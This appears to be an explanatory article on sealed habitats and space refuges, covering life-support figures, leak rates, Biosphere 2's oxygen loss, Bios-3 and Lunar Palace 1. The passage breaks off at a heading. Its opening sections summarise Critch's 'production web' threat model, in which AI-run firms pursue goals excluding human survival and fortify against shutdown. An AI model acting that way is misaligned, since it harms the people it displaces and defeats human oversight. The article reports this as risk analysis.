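# Sealed habitats and off-world refuges as a fallback for human survival

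## What a sealed refuge is and why AI could make one necessary

A sealed refuge is a habitat that keeps people alive without taking air, water or food from its surroundings. It could be a bunker or a domed town on Earth, a station in orbit, or a settlement on the Moon or Mars. Nobody has built one that works for long. A nuclear submarine makes its own breathable air for months but draws water from the sea. The International Space Station (ISS) recycles most of its air and water but gets its food from cargo ships.

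People who study global catastrophes have mostly thought of refuges as insurance against disasters such as nuclear war or a pandemic. Advanced AI adds a different reason to want one, because AI-run mining, manufacturing and energy use could grow so much and so quickly that they change the planet. Companies or states that hand production over to AI could compete so hard that they use up farmland and water, pollute the air or wreck the climate, and people would die even though no one intended to kill them.

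### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, gave the first detailed account of how this might happen. "Multipolar" means that many AI systems and institutions share power and no single one rules. The blogger Scott Alexander had used the name "ascended economy" in 2016 for a network of companies that runs without humans and gradually stops serving them, but Critch worked out the steps.

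Critch's story begins with software that automates management. Firms that refuse it fall behind, so nearly all adopt it. The most automated firms negotiate and deliver fastest, which makes them one another's best trading partners. Soon some of them are supplying each other with everything they need: materials, real estate, construction, utilities, and products from manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Critch calls this loop the production web. It needs no outside input, including human labour.

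Life improves for a while. Workers leave with generous retirement packages and goods become very cheap. Regulators lose track of how the firms operate, and courts see no harm to consumers. By the time people agree that the firms' objectives do not include human survival, the facilities are too widespread, well defended and essential to meeting basic needs for anyone to shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which humans need and the machines do not, dwindle until no humans survive.

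Critch tells the story four times. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers, and in another the banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed. The ending stays the same because competitive pressure drives the process, whoever plays each part. This is what "agent-agnostic" in the title means. Fixing or closing one company may therefore achieve little, since a competitor takes over its role.

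The fourth version is much faster. Early in its second year, automated organisations begin covering the Earth with factories that build factories. Each takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day. Taken literally, this means the number of factories grows sixfold every day, so one factory would become about sixty million in ten days. Metal and electricity would run out long before then, and Critch takes no position on how fast such growth could really be. The three largest organisations also divide the planet and the space above it into sectors that they fortify against each other, so a habitat in orbit would be inside one of these sectors.

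Critch and Russell (2023) retold the story in *TASRA*, adding climate damage to the list of harms, and considered how it might end. In their best case, people shut down the production web and then go through decades of economic dislocation, possibly with famine. In their worst case, humans fight the automated companies, or die before they organise a defence.

All of this is illustration, supported by analogy. Critch and Russell cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, with nobody in particular responsible. They also cite algal blooms, which sustain themselves on sunlight and seawater and sometimes poison swimmers as a side effect. These examples make it believable that a self-sustaining process can do harm without intent, but they are weak evidence that an economy would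 keep doing harm until everyone was dead. After the flash crash, for example, people stepped in and reversed the damage.

One objection is that if AI systems did what their owners wanted, a company's shareholders would presumably order a halt before they suffocated. Critch and Russell would answer that people may be unable to agree on when and how much to slow down, since whoever slows first loses business. Governments face the same problem. In the version of the scenario in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), some countries pass laws requiring human oversight, and others immediately offer tax breaks to attract the automated companies, which bring in revenue without needing schools or hospitals. The scenario therefore requires either AI systems that do not really serve their owners or owners who cannot reach an agreement. Critch and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagree about whether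 supporting humans would even cost enough for competition to eliminate it.

Suppose it does happen, but some AI systems still act to keep humans alive and free. They might run too small a share of the world's industry to stop the rest. Perhaps they could hold some land and fence out mining robots, but smoke and heat would still reach it through the shared atmosphere. They could still try to protect people inside a sealed building. Running one habitat is a far smaller problem than restraining everyone else's factories, although the habitat would remain in a world that others control.

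### Three kinds of refuge

In *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (2015), Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra proposed "surface-independence", complete isolation from the Earth's surface, as the standard for a good refuge. They considered sites underground, underwater and in space. For damage that spreads through a whole planet, it helps to sort refuges by what surrounds them.

Sealed enclaves on Earth include bunkers, caverns, underwater stations and airtight buildings on the surface. They have normal gravity and nearby raw materials, and builders can reach them by truck. But they stay in contact with the damaged planet and have to release their waste heat into its rock, water, ice or air.

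Off-world refuges include orbital habitats and settlements on the Moon, Mars or another body. Orbital habitats circle the Earth, another body or the Sun. They have plentiful sunlight and are far from the ruined surface, but all their material has to be brought from elsewhere. Settlements have ground to dig into and minerals to mine, but there is no breathable air outside and help is far away. The usual objection to both is their cost, which Baum and colleagues suggest lowering by attaching refuges to space missions that governments or companies would fly anyway.

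A refuge needs more than an airtight seal. Baum and colleagues want it occupied at all times, since a catastrophe may come without warning, and by enough people to repopulate the world. They also recommend secrecy, stores of seeds and tools, and a way to monitor conditions outside so that the inhabitants know when to leave, which assumes that they will eventually be able to.

### What one person needs each day

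Spacecraft designers have worked out what a human body takes in and gives off, and their figures apply just as well to a bunker. NASA's *Life Support Baseline Values and Assumptions Document* (2018) is the standard collection, and Ewert, Chen and Powell (2022) published a later edition. The 2018 values below are for an 82-kilogram crew member who exercises daily. The washing figure is for a mature base on another planet, with a shower, a laundry and a flushing toilet.

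| Taken in | Per day | Given off | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 0.82 kg | Carbon dioxide | 1.04 kg |
| Food, dry | about 0.8 kg | Urine | 1.68 kg |
| Water in the food | about 0.7 kg | Water vapour and sweat | 1.9 kg |
| Drinking water | 2.5 kg | Faeces | 0.12 kg |
| Washing and flushing water | 7.3 kg | Heat | 12 megajoules |

Twelve megajoules a day is an average of 139 watts. The familiar figure of 100 watts per person fits a small adult better. NASA estimates about 104 watts for a crew member at the 5th percentile of body size.

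A person takes in about 4.8 kilograms of matter each day and puts out about the same amount. *Astronaut Mass Balance for Long Duration Missions* (Ewert and Stromgren, 2019) starts from the principle that if a person's weight holds steady, inputs and outputs must match over weeks or months. Most of the dry food leaves the body as carbon dioxide and water, and the dry solids in all the body's wastes come to only about 0.11 kilograms a day. Because the body rearranges matter without using it up, a habitat with enough energy could in principle turn everything back into air, water and food.

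The body's needs, such as oxygen, vary within fairly narrow limits, but people can largely choose how much water they use for washing. ISS crews have no shower or laundry, and NASA allots them 0.7 kilograms of water a day for hygiene and flushing. Crews at a simulated Mars base on Devon Island in the Canadian Arctic used 7.8 kilograms. NASA's 1990 plans for a space station, which the National Space Society's *Regenerative Life Support* reproduces, allowed more than 25 kilograms a day for washing alone, nearly half of it for clothes. Inhabitants could give up much of that water in an emergency.

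### Closure, leaks and resupply

A habitat's closure is the share of the material its occupants use that comes from recycling. The National Academies' *Advanced Technology for Human Support in Space* (1997) contrasts open-loop systems, which provide everything from storage or deliveries, with closed-loop systems, which start with a supply and recover useful resources from waste. Both need energy from outside the system.

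A store that would last a time T with no recycling lasts T / (1 − C) at closure C. Six months of supplies would therefore last five years at 90 percent closure, 25 years at 98 percent and 50 years at 99 percent. The last few percentage points add more time than all the earlier ones, and only complete closure removes the time limit.

A single closure figure can mislead, however, because survival depends on whichever necessary substance runs out first. By the quantities in the table, a habitat that recycled all its oxygen and water but grew no food would be about 88 percent closed by mass. The figure is that high because people use far more water by mass than anything else, but the inhabitants would still starve when the food ran out.

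Leak rate is the share of a habitat's air that it loses to the outside, or exchanges with it, in a given time. NASA gives 0.05 percent a day as a typical design maximum for spacecraft and 0.14 percent as the upper value. Replacing a year's losses would take air equal to 18 percent of the habitat's total at the lower rate and 51 percent at the higher. At the same leak rate, a habitat with more air per person loses more per person. A refuge with large greenhouses might hold 2,000 cubic metres of air per person, weighing about 2.4 tonnes. At 0.05 percent a day, it would leak 1.2 kilograms of air per person daily, which is more than the weight of oxygen a person consumes in a day. On Earth, where the pressure outside is similar, contamination from air leaking in is a greater danger than the loss of air.

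Resupply is material from outside that replaces what the habitat loses, wears out or fails to recycle. It includes cargo flights and ice that a Mars settlement digs up. The ISS shows how hard it is to do without resupply. Ewert and Stromgren calculate that equipment like the station's should recover 5.33 kilograms of water per person per day, more than the 5.03 needed. The station still needs water deliveries because modules leak, spacewalks and experiments use water, and recycling machines lose some whenever they are down for maintenance. Part of the surplus is also water that arrives in packaged food and wet wipes, not recycled water.

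The ISS uses physicochemical life support, in which machines renew air and water by filtering, electrolysis and chemical reactions. An electric current splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, and the crew breathes the oxygen. The hydrogen reacts with exhaled carbon dioxide to produce some water and methane, which the station vents into space. Other machines condense moisture from the air and distil urine. Ewert and Stromgren describe the air and water loops as almost completely closed, and food production in space as a technology at an early stage.

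Bioregenerative life support uses living things to recycle air and waste. Plants take up carbon dioxide, give off oxygen and produce food, while microbes break down waste into nutrients for the plants. Hybrid systems combine organisms with machines. According to *Comparison of Bioregenerative and Physical/Chemical Life Support Systems* (2006), government research programmes had long assumed that crops would sustain future bases, yet even the most advanced systems then in prospect relied on machines for water and oxygen and on Earth for food. That is a reasonable choice for a space agency, but a refuge from a ruined Earth would have to grow food or make it chemically once its stores ran out. Baum and colleagues regard chemical synthesis as more energy-efficient than photosynthesis, though the food may be less pleasant to eat.

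### Months or generations

A refuge for a few months can rely mostly on stored supplies. At 4.8 kilograms per person per day, a hundred people need about 88 tonnes of food, oxygen and drinking water for half a year without recycling. That is a modest amount to store in a bunker, but expensive to launch. Broken machines can be repaired with stored spares, and the group can be any size as long as its members get along.

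Over thirty years the same hundred people would eat about 1,650 tonnes of food. That is a lot of mass to store, and NASA puts the shelf life of even its long-life packaged food at five years at most. Equipment also wears out. NASA's options for spare parts range from carrying none, to deliveries and limited remanufacturing, to making every piece of equipment locally from local materials. A short-lived refuge can rely on a stock of parts. One that must last for generations has to make nearly everything, including the machines that make the parts, and its people must have children and train them to do the work.

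The kind of refuge people would need depends on what happens outside. Smoke from a nuclear war eventually clears and pandemics end, so the inhabitants Baum and colleagues have in mind can expect to come out again. A production web would keep doing damage for as long as its factories ran. Even the best ending that Critch and Russell describe involves decades of hardship after a shutdown. A refuge good for a few months would help if human-friendly AIs were close to regaining control, or if it bought time to finish a better refuge. Otherwise people would need the demanding kind, for which engineers have much less experience to draw on. The longest stay on the surface of Mars in NASA's planning assumptions is 619 days.

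## Keeping the air breathable and what Biosphere 2 showed

People use oxygen to burn the carbon in their food, and they breathe out carbon dioxide. Soil microbes do the same with dead leaves, roots and compost. Plants use light to run the reaction the other way:

CO₂ + H₂O → CH₂O + O₂

Plants use carbon dioxide and water to make sugars and other plant matter, represented as CH₂O, and release about one molecule of oxygen for each molecule of carbon dioxide they take up. People and microbes reverse this process in about the same ratio, so the oxygen in a sealed habitat holds steady only if plants take up carbon as fast as people and microbes release it. A crop adds oxygen to the air while it grows, and the same amount is used up once people have eaten the crop and microbes have rotted the leftovers. A farm that grows exactly enough food for its people therefore also replaces the oxygen they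 breathe and absorbs the carbon dioxide they exhale. Peat or compost brought in from outside upsets this balance, because microbes breaking it down use oxygen that the habitat's plants did not produce.

Earth's atmosphere is so large that its gases can be produced and consumed at different rates for a very long time before the air changes much. The geochemist Wallace Broecker writes in *Et tu, O2?* that Earth's plants need about 2,000 years to make as much oxygen as the air contains. The plants in Biosphere 2, a sealed glass building in Arizona, needed one year to make as much as the building's air contained. Nelson, Dempster and colleagues (1994) estimate in *Atmospheric Dynamics and Bioregenerative Technologies in a Soil-Based Ecological Life Support System* that Earth's soils hold about twice as much organic carbon as its air, while the soil in Biosphere 2 held over 5,000 times as much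 as its air. Carbon dioxide stays in Earth's air for about three years on average, but it stayed in Biosphere 2's for four days. Its concentration there changed by 500 to 600 parts per million between day and night, and averaged 2,466 parts per million in December 1991 and 1,060 the following June. The readings followed sunlight so closely that staff could tell from them when a cloud had passed over.

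### The building and its crew

Biosphere 2 (Earth being the first) is by far the largest sealed habitat that people have lived in. According to Rosen (2015) in *Benchmarks*, the philanthropist Ed Bass paid the $150 million to $200 million it cost, and the aim was to test ways of colonising Mars. Edge Effects' *Biosphere 2* adds that Bass and his friends also wanted a shelter in case an ecological crisis left Earth dead. That makes it one of the few serious attempts at the kind of refuge that a production web might force people into.

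Biosphere 2 covers 1.28 hectares, a little under two football pitches. Nelson, Burgess and colleagues (1993) describe its layout in *Using a Closed Ecological System to Study Earth's Biosphere*. One wing held a rainforest, a savannah, a desert, a marsh and an ocean with a coral reef, and the other held a farm and the living quarters. Glass panes on a steel frame sealed the top, and a stainless steel liner sealed the bottom. The designers put in about 3,000 species, more than they expected to survive, so that if one died out another could take over its role.

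Biosphere 2 was designed to keep matter inside but draw energy from outside. Sunlight came through the glass, and gas-fired generators outside supplied electricity for machinery, heating and cooling. The electrical load inside the building averaged 800 kilowatts, or 100 kilowatts per crew member, with another 1,200 kilowatts listed for external support. A refuge would have to generate that power itself or manage with much less.

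Four men and four women entered Biosphere 2 on 26 September 1991 and came out exactly two years later. They had more outside help than a strict test would allow. One of them, Jane Poynter, left for medical treatment and returned with a duffel bag, though she maintains it held no vital supplies. About the air, 10 percent leaked out over the first four months, while engineers were experimenting with different pressures, and they pumped in replacement air in December 1991. Later the project sent in predatory mites and parasitic wasps to fight pests.

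Rosen reports that within six months the crew had also split into two factions over whether to keep to the original plan or attempt more ambitious science. The two sides eventually stopped speaking. Many of the crew were depressed, partly because of hunger and isolation. In *Biosphere 2 Oxygen and other Questions*, a message sent from inside after sixteen months, Taber MacCallum (1993) said about the crew's relations only that "group dynamics are quite exciting".

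### Food, weight and lost species

According to Allen and Nelson (1999), the original aim was to grow all the crew's food. Accounts of how much they grew range from 80 percent to a complete diet. The best source is *Food Production and Nutrition in Biosphere 2* (Silverstone and Nelson, 1996), because Sally Silverstone managed the food and weighed out each day's allotment. Over the two years, the farm yielded 1,823 kilocalories per person per day and the crew ate 2,216, so the farm supplied 82 percent of their calories. The rest came from seed stock and from crops they had grown and stored in the building before closure, according to the Biosphere Foundation's *BIO2 Scientific and Engineering Accomplishments 1991-1993* (2014). The 90 percent figure in Nelson and colleagues' 1993 article covers only the earlier part of the closure.

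The crew ate too little at first. Walford, Harris and Gunion (1992) put the early diet at 1,780 kilocalories a day, somewhat below Silverstone's records for the same period. The eight people together weighed 540 kilograms at the start, 443 after a year and 468 at the end. Individual losses over the two years ranged from 6 to 23 percent. The crew slowly regained weight in the second year on about 2,300 kilocalories a day, so the farm's average output was perhaps a fifth short of what eight fairly light people needed. They stayed healthy in other respects, and their cholesterol and blood pressure dropped.

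Lack of light limited the harvest more than anything else. The glass and its frame blocked more than half the sunlight, and both winters were unusually cloudy. One wheat crop that received three times as much light as another yielded six times as much grain. Mites and root worms also ruined crops the crew had counted on, so they relied heavily on sweet potatoes, which supplied more than a quarter of their home-grown calories. Farming, processing and cooking took 45 percent of the crew's working time.

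Waste recycling went better. The crew composted crop waste and animal manure. They treated their own sewage in tanks and then in lagoons of water plants, and used the outflow to irrigate the fields. Nelson and colleagues describe this as complete regeneration of human and animal waste, which earlier sealed habitats had not achieved.

The wild areas lost many species, though the designers had expected some extinctions. EBSCO's *Biosphere 2* reports the loss of 19 of 25 vertebrate species. Macmillan's *A desert experiment gone awry*, a textbook chapter, puts the loss at over a third of all plants and animals, including every pollinating insect. Cockroaches and an aggressive species of ant multiplied, and morning glory vines smothered other plants. The farm kept producing for two years without pollinators, but in a refuge occupied for decades, people would have to pollinate by hand any plant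 that depends on insects to set seed, or do without it.

### Where the oxygen went

The air threatened the crew's lives more directly than these other problems did. Dempster (2008) reports in *Tightly closed ecological systems reveal atmospheric subtleties* that oxygen fell from 20.9 percent of the air at closure to 14.4 percent in mid-January 1993, 475 days later, or about 140 parts per million a day. Earth's atmosphere was losing about 2 parts per million a year at the time, by Broecker's account, so its oxygen level would have taken some 70 years to fall as far as Biosphere 2's did on an average day.

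The crew's breathing could not explain the loss of oxygen. The building started with about 40 tonnes, and at NASA's figure of 0.82 kilograms a day each, eight people would take sixteen years to breathe it all, even without plants. MacCallum put the missing oxygen at 12 tonnes, which works out at 25 kilograms a day, nearly four times what the crew used.

Soil microbes consumed most of the lost oxygen. The builders wanted a farm that needed no chemical fertiliser, so they used peat moss and compost for a quarter of its soil. Nelson and colleagues estimate that the soils of the whole building contained 540 tonnes of organic carbon. Microbes would need about 1,440 tonnes of oxygen to break all of that down, more than thirty times what the air held. According to another chapter of the Macmillan textbook, some scientists had warned that rich soil would sharply raise carbon dioxide levels, but the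 project overruled its advisers. The plants were young and short of light, so they could not replace oxygen fast enough. Broecker writes that respiration used about 30 percent more oxygen each day than photosynthesis produced.

Microbes give off about one molecule of carbon dioxide for every molecule of oxygen they use, so the missing oxygen should have raised carbon dioxide to around 65,000 parts per million. In January 1993 it averaged 3,500. The crew had a machine, designed by MacCallum, that removed carbon dioxide by dissolving it in sodium hydroxide and then turning it into limestone, which they could later heat to 950 °C to release the gas for their plants. But the machine accounted for only a fifth of the loss. MacCallum had two theories about the rest. Iron or something similar in the soil might have been rusting and using up oxygen directly, or carbon dioxide might have been turning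 into limestone in the soil.

The second theory had the right chemistry in the wrong place. Carbon dioxide was turning into limestone in the building's bare concrete walls. Cement contains calcium hydroxide, which reacts with the gas:

CO₂ + Ca(OH)₂ → CaCO₃ + H₂O

Concrete outdoors also absorbs carbon dioxide and turns it into limestone, but slowly. Carbon dioxide was several times more concentrated inside Biosphere 2 than outside. Grant Hawkins, who led the development of a computer simulation of the building, says concrete under such conditions can absorb more than ten times as much before it is saturated. Plants would have returned the oxygen in that carbon dioxide to the air, but they could not use the gas once it had become limestone.

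Jeff Severinghaus, then a graduate student at Columbia University, worked this out with colleagues and published it in *Oxygen Loss in Biosphere 2* (1994). Rosen recounts that they drilled cores from concrete inside and outside the building, and that the inside cores had changed chemically to a much greater depth. They also used carbon isotopes to estimate how much carbon dioxide the concrete was absorbing, according to Engel and Odum's *Simulation of community metabolism and atmospheric carbon dioxide and oxygen concentrations* (1999). Plants absorb carbon-12 noticeably faster than the heavier carbon-13, but the difference is much smaller for concrete, so the ratio left in the air depends on how the carbon dioxide is divided between plants and concrete.

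The concrete in Biosphere 2 also protected the crew by absorbing carbon dioxide, though this removed the usual warning that oxygen was falling. In most sealed rooms, carbon dioxide becomes a problem long before oxygen does. MacCallum put the start of health difficulties at around 10,000 parts per million, or 1 percent, and when people's breathing has raised carbon dioxide that far, oxygen has dropped only from 21 to about 20 percent. The underlying fault was the excess carbon in the soil, so if the builders had coated the concrete and changed nothing else, carbon dioxide would probably have reached harmful levels well before oxygen ran low, even allowing for some extra plant growth.

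By January 1993 the crew were exhausted and had headaches. Managers decided to add oxygen after Roy Walford, the crew's physician, could not complete a simple calculation. Broecker compares the air to that at 17,000 feet, about 5,200 metres. This seems too high. Nelson and colleagues equate 16 percent oxygen in the building with an altitude of 3,300 metres, and by their method 14.4 percent corresponds to about 4,100 metres. If oxygen had kept falling at the same average rate, it would have been below 11 percent by the planned end of the closure. That is equivalent to an altitude of over 6,000 metres, higher than anyone lives permanently.

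Tank trucks brought about 10 tonnes of liquid oxygen, and by 27 January the level was back to 17.5 percent. Machines that recover oxygen from carbon dioxide, as some spacecraft systems do, would have made little difference by then. MacCallum pointed out that even in summer the air was losing 0.26 percentage points of oxygen a month and contained only 0.12 percent carbon dioxide. Converting all of that carbon dioxide would have replaced about two weeks' loss of oxygen.

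### What a leak conceals and what it costs

Nobody would have noticed any of this in a leakier building, because fresh air would have made up the difference. Dempster shows why with a simple equation. If C is the oxygen concentration inside, C₀ the concentration outside, r the share of the air exchanged with the outside each day and L the daily loss to soil and concrete, then

dC/dt = r(C₀ − C) − L

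As oxygen falls, leakage brings in more of it each day, so if L is constant, the concentration eventually levels off at C₀ − L/r. The table applies the equation with a steady loss of 146 parts per million a day, which reproduces the fall in oxygen at Biosphere 2 when the leak rate is set to its actual value of about 10 percent a year.

| Air exchanged with outside | Oxygen after 475 days |
|---|---|
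| None | 14.0% |
| 10% a year (Biosphere 2) | 14.4% |
| 100% a year | 17.0% |
| 1% a day | 19.5% |
| 10% a day | 20.8% |

If Biosphere 2 had leaked 1 percent of its air a day, its oxygen would have levelled off at 19.5 percent within a year, and nobody would have felt ill. Dempster says a leak of that size would have hidden the decline, which is slightly too strong because a decent meter can detect the drop. At 10 percent a day, the drop would be barely measurable. NASA's sealed plant-growing chamber leaked between 1.9 and 10 percent a day, and Nelson and colleagues give a range of 1 to 10 percent for earlier sealed systems. People lived in some of those systems for months, but good air in a chamber that leaks this much is weak evidence that its plants and people were in balance.

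To keep its leak down to 10 percent a year, Biosphere 2 had to absorb daily changes in the volume of its air. Air expands on a warm afternoon and shrinks at night, which forces it through any gap. Two large chambers, known as lungs, had flexible membranes that rose and fell with these changes. They kept the pressure inside within 8 pascals of the pressure outside, less than a ten-thousandth of an atmosphere. Dempster estimates that all the flaws in 80 kilometres of caulked joints and 16 kilometres of welds were equivalent to a single hole 19 millimetres across.

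A habitat in a vacuum cannot recover the air it leaks. If it leaks 10 percent of its remaining air each year, the share left after t years is e^(−0.1t), which is 61 percent after five years, 37 percent after ten and 0.7 percent after fifty. Even if everything else were in perfect balance, in less than four years the crew would have as little oxygen to breathe as the Biosphere 2 crew had when their oxygen was at its lowest.

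Keeping the pressure constant instead means replacing a tenth of the air every year, or five atmospheres over fifty years. The air in Biosphere 2 weighed about 170 tonnes, so a habitat of that size would need 17 tonnes a year, or 850 tonnes over the fifty years. For a crew of eight, this comes to 5.8 kilograms per person per day, more than the 4.8 kilograms of food, water and oxygen each person consumes. To keep 90 percent of its air for fifty years without replacement, the habitat could leak only about 0.2 percent a year. NASA's typical design maximum for spacecraft works out to 18 percent a year.

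The comparison also makes Biosphere 2 look more airtight than it was, because almost no pressure pushed its air out. In a vacuum, the pressure difference would be more than ten thousand times larger. If the glass did not burst, air would escape at close to the speed of sound, and the building would lose half of it through Dempster's 19-millimetre hole within about two months. To keep leakage to 10 percent a year, an off-world refuge of the same size would need a strong pressure hull with roughly a hundredth of that total hole area.

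In a sealed enclave on Earth, contamination is the greater danger, and the same equation describes a pollutant leaking in. At a leak rate of 10 percent a year, a gas that nothing inside absorbs would reach half its outdoor concentration after seven years and 99 percent after fifty. The occupants could prevent this by keeping the pressure slightly higher indoors, so that air only leaks outward, but they would then have to replace the lost air from stores or through filters.

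### Failure or a first test

Many observers at the time called the project a failure. The scientific advisory committee resigned in 1993, frustrated with the management and the lack of progress. In a 1996 article that Rosen quotes, the scientists Joel Cohen and David Tilman concluded that "there is no demonstrated alternative to maintaining the viability of Earth". They were right by the standard of a refuge, because the system could not keep eight people supplied with oxygen for two years without deliveries by tank truck, which a refuge on a ruined planet could not get.

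The people who built Biosphere 2 consider it a successful first trial. In *The Legacy of Biosphere 2 for the Study of Biospherics*, Allen, Nelson and Alling (2003) argue that designers now know to plan for the concrete and for other surprises. A fair amount of evidence supports this. Once Severinghaus and his colleagues had found the cause, the remedies were ordinary: less organic matter in the soil, more light for the plants and a coating on the concrete, which later managers applied. The soil was probably also correcting itself as microbes used up the compost. In January and February 1995, Engel and Odum measured respiration at 25 grams of oxygen per square metre per day and photosynthesis at 23 grams. That 9 percent excess of respiration, in the darkest part of the year, looks much better than Broecker's 30 percent, although the readings varied widely from day to day and no crew was living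 there. Lunar Palace 365, a later Chinese experiment in a much smaller sealed habitat, kept its air far steadier.

The second closure also went better in some respects. Between September 1993 and March 1994, the staff added lamps over the most shaded crops, made more room for planting, rebuilt the composting system and brought in about 60 new crop varieties, along with toads and geckos to eat the cockroaches. A crew of seven then moved in. Marino, Mahato and colleagues (1999), in *The agricultural biome of Biosphere 2*, report markedly higher yields than in the first closure, due partly to experience and partly to the improvements.

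But new managers ended that run in September 1994, after six months. By then nitrous oxide had also built up. Soil microbes give off the gas, and ultraviolet light destroys it in the upper atmosphere, but the glass of Biosphere 2 kept ultraviolet light out. According to Macmillan, the gas became concentrated enough to interfere with the body's production of vitamin B12 and risk brain damage.

The slow buildup of nitrous oxide is the best reason to doubt that fixing the known errors would be enough. Carbon dioxide went out of range within days or weeks, so designers had already seen the problem in a small test building and prepared for it. The oxygen loss took months to become serious, and the nitrous oxide buildup took up to three years. After eighteen months, one of the farm plots had become too salty and the rice paddies were losing nitrogen. There could be even slower faults that a two-year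 run would not reveal. Dempster, who is not a critic of the project, says that such tests need to last as long as people intend to rely on the system, "years, even decades or more".

Running one building for two years can prove that something is possible. Biosphere 2 proved that engineers can seal more than a hectare almost airtight, that lagoons and compost can treat a crew's waste, and that eight people can grow most of their food on a fifth of a hectare if they accept going hungry. Such a run can also expose faults whose physical causes people then understand well enough to remove, but it cannot show how often a sealed habitat would fail. If serious failures strike at random, even two years without one would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with an average of one every eight months. Showing at the same confidence that serious failures happen less than once in fifty years would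 take 150 years of trouble-free operation, in one habitat or added up across many, which is longer than the century of experiments the builders had planned.

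## Recycling food, water and waste

Crops make at least as much waste as food. In one experiment in Bios-3, a steel habitat that Soviet scientists built underground in the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk in 1972, the plants produced 1,442 grams of dry matter a day. Only 681 grams of that was edible, according to Gitelson and Lisovsky (2008), in *Creation of Closed Ecological Life Support Systems*. The rest was straw, stems, leaves and roots, which contained carbon from the habitat's air and minerals from its water. Unless the carbon and minerals were recycled, later crops would run short of them.

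People breathe out most of the carbon in their food, so it returns to the air without processing. Most of the nitrogen and salt leaves in urine. Faeces and crop waste contain the rest, which plants cannot use until it is broken down. Burning does this in minutes, returning the carbon as carbon dioxide and leaving minerals in the ash, but most of the nitrogen escapes as a gas that crops cannot absorb. Microbes take weeks but keep more of the nitrogen in a usable form, and they leave a tough residue of half-rotted straw.

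Water is easier, because plants purify it. They release most of the water they draw up as vapour from their leaves, and the vapour condenses on cold surfaces. In 2016 four people lived for 180 days in a test habitat in Shenzhen, China. *Water management in a controlled ecological life support system* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports that the habitat collected 917 litres of condensed water a day, over 98 percent of it from plants. The crew needed only 51 litres a day for drinking and washing. Nearly all the rest went back to the roots, and the same 23 cubic metres of water lasted the whole experiment.

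### Where Bios-3 lost material

The Krasnoyarsk team sealed crews into Bios-3 three times, for six, four and five months, and carefully recorded what went in and out. In the last run, over the winter of 1983 to 1984, two men lived with 63 square metres of wheat, vegetables and chufa, a sedge with oily tubers. Salisbury, Gitelson and Lisovsky (1997) calculate in *Bios-3* that each crew member would have needed 13.1 kilograms of supplies a day without recycling. Recycling cut this to 0.6 kilograms, making the habitat about 95 percent closed.

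The habitat kept only about 20 percent of its minerals and 40 percent of its nitrogen. The men fed their urine to the wheat but dried and stored their faeces. They burned the straw and did not return the ash to the nutrient solution. Freeze-dried meat came in through an airlock once a month. By weight, the habitat imported more fertiliser than food. The 0.6 kilograms that each man still needed included 350 grams of chemicals to feed the plants and 208 grams of food.

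Salisbury and colleagues call material that drops out of the cycle "deadlock substances". Some of it is easy to release by soaking straw in water, which draws out many of the minerals. Acid can extract more from ash and dried faeces, but then the habitat needs a supply of acid. The researchers doubt that such losses can ever reach zero, and conclude that a base on the Moon or Mars would always need deliveries or local raw materials, such as carbon dioxide from the Martian air.

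### A year in Lunar Palace 1

Beihang University in Beijing has kept people in a nearly closed loop for longer than anyone else with so small a farm. Its Lunar Palace 365 experiment ran for 370 days in Lunar Palace 1, a sealed habitat of 500 cubic metres with 120 square metres of crops on three-tier shelves. Eight volunteers took turns in two groups of four. The first group lived inside for 60 days, the second for the next 200, and the first again for the last 110 (Fu, Liu and colleagues, *A case for supporting human long-term survival on the moon*, 2024). According to Beihang University's *Volunteers in Lunar Palace 1 Complete Experiment and Set Record* (2018), the experiment began on 10 May 2017 and ended on 15 May 2018, five days later than planned. The organisers had staged the delay to test the crew's reaction.

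The volunteers grew 35 kinds of plants, including five staple crops, and recycled all their oxygen and water. The farm supplied all their plant-based food, which made up 73 percent of their diet by dry weight and 83 percent by fresh weight. The rest came from outside and was presumably mostly meat and other animal products. Mealworms fed on straw and old leaves added a little protein. The volunteers each ate about 1,950 to 2,200 kilocalories a day. This was no more than the Biosphere 2 crew ate, but the volunteers did less heavy work and stayed healthy.

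The crew mixed their faeces with straw and mealworm droppings in a fermenter, where microbes broke down 67 percent of the solids and gave off 670 grams of carbon dioxide a day, which went to the crops. The crew used some of the residue as a growing medium and compressed and stored the rest. In an earlier 105-day run in the same habitat, described in *How to establish a bioregenerative life support system for long-term crewed missions* (2016), microbes broke down 41 percent of the solids.

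A sealed habitat can recycle all of its waste only if it grows all of its food. If it imports food and breaks down all of the waste, the added carbon upsets the balance of gases in the air, as imported compost did in Biosphere 2. A habitat that imports food therefore has to set aside a matching amount of waste without breaking it down.

The crew produced 7,130 grams of urine a day and got 7,110 grams of liquid back, a reported recovery of 99.7 percent by weight. Since urine is nearly all water, that figure reveals little about the recovery of nitrogen, which is what the crops need from it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Water recycle system in an artificial closed ecosystem*, describe nitrogen recovery as partial. In the 105-day run it was 20.5 percent.

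Carbon dioxide averaged 1,241 parts per million and ranged from 246 to 4,131, whereas in Bios-3 it had once passed 20,000. One long peak followed the change of crew on day 60, because the incoming group's metabolism was about 10 percent faster. Above 3,000 parts per million, the gas began to slow the plants' growth, so they absorbed less of it and the level rose further. Another long peak came when the experimenters held back the wheat. Both times, the operators restored the balance by changing the soybeans' hours of light and the fermenter's speed. Oxygen stayed between 20.1 and 21.5 percent throughout.

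These adjustments matter because a farm that suits one crew can be too small for another. *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space* (2026) recounts that in the 105-day run, 69 square metres of plants could not keep up with the breathing of three men but balanced that of one man and two women. A refuge would need spare growing area or machines that can take over part of the plants' work, because its occupants cannot be chosen by metabolism and children grow.

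In the last month the team cut the power for two, three and four hours. With the lamps off, carbon dioxide rose by 250 to 310 parts per million an hour, and it settled within 12 to 24 hours after the power came back. The recovery is encouraging, but the outages were short. At the same rate, a blackout of 30 to 37 hours would have brought the air to 10,000 parts per million, roughly where health problems begin.

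### How other systems compare

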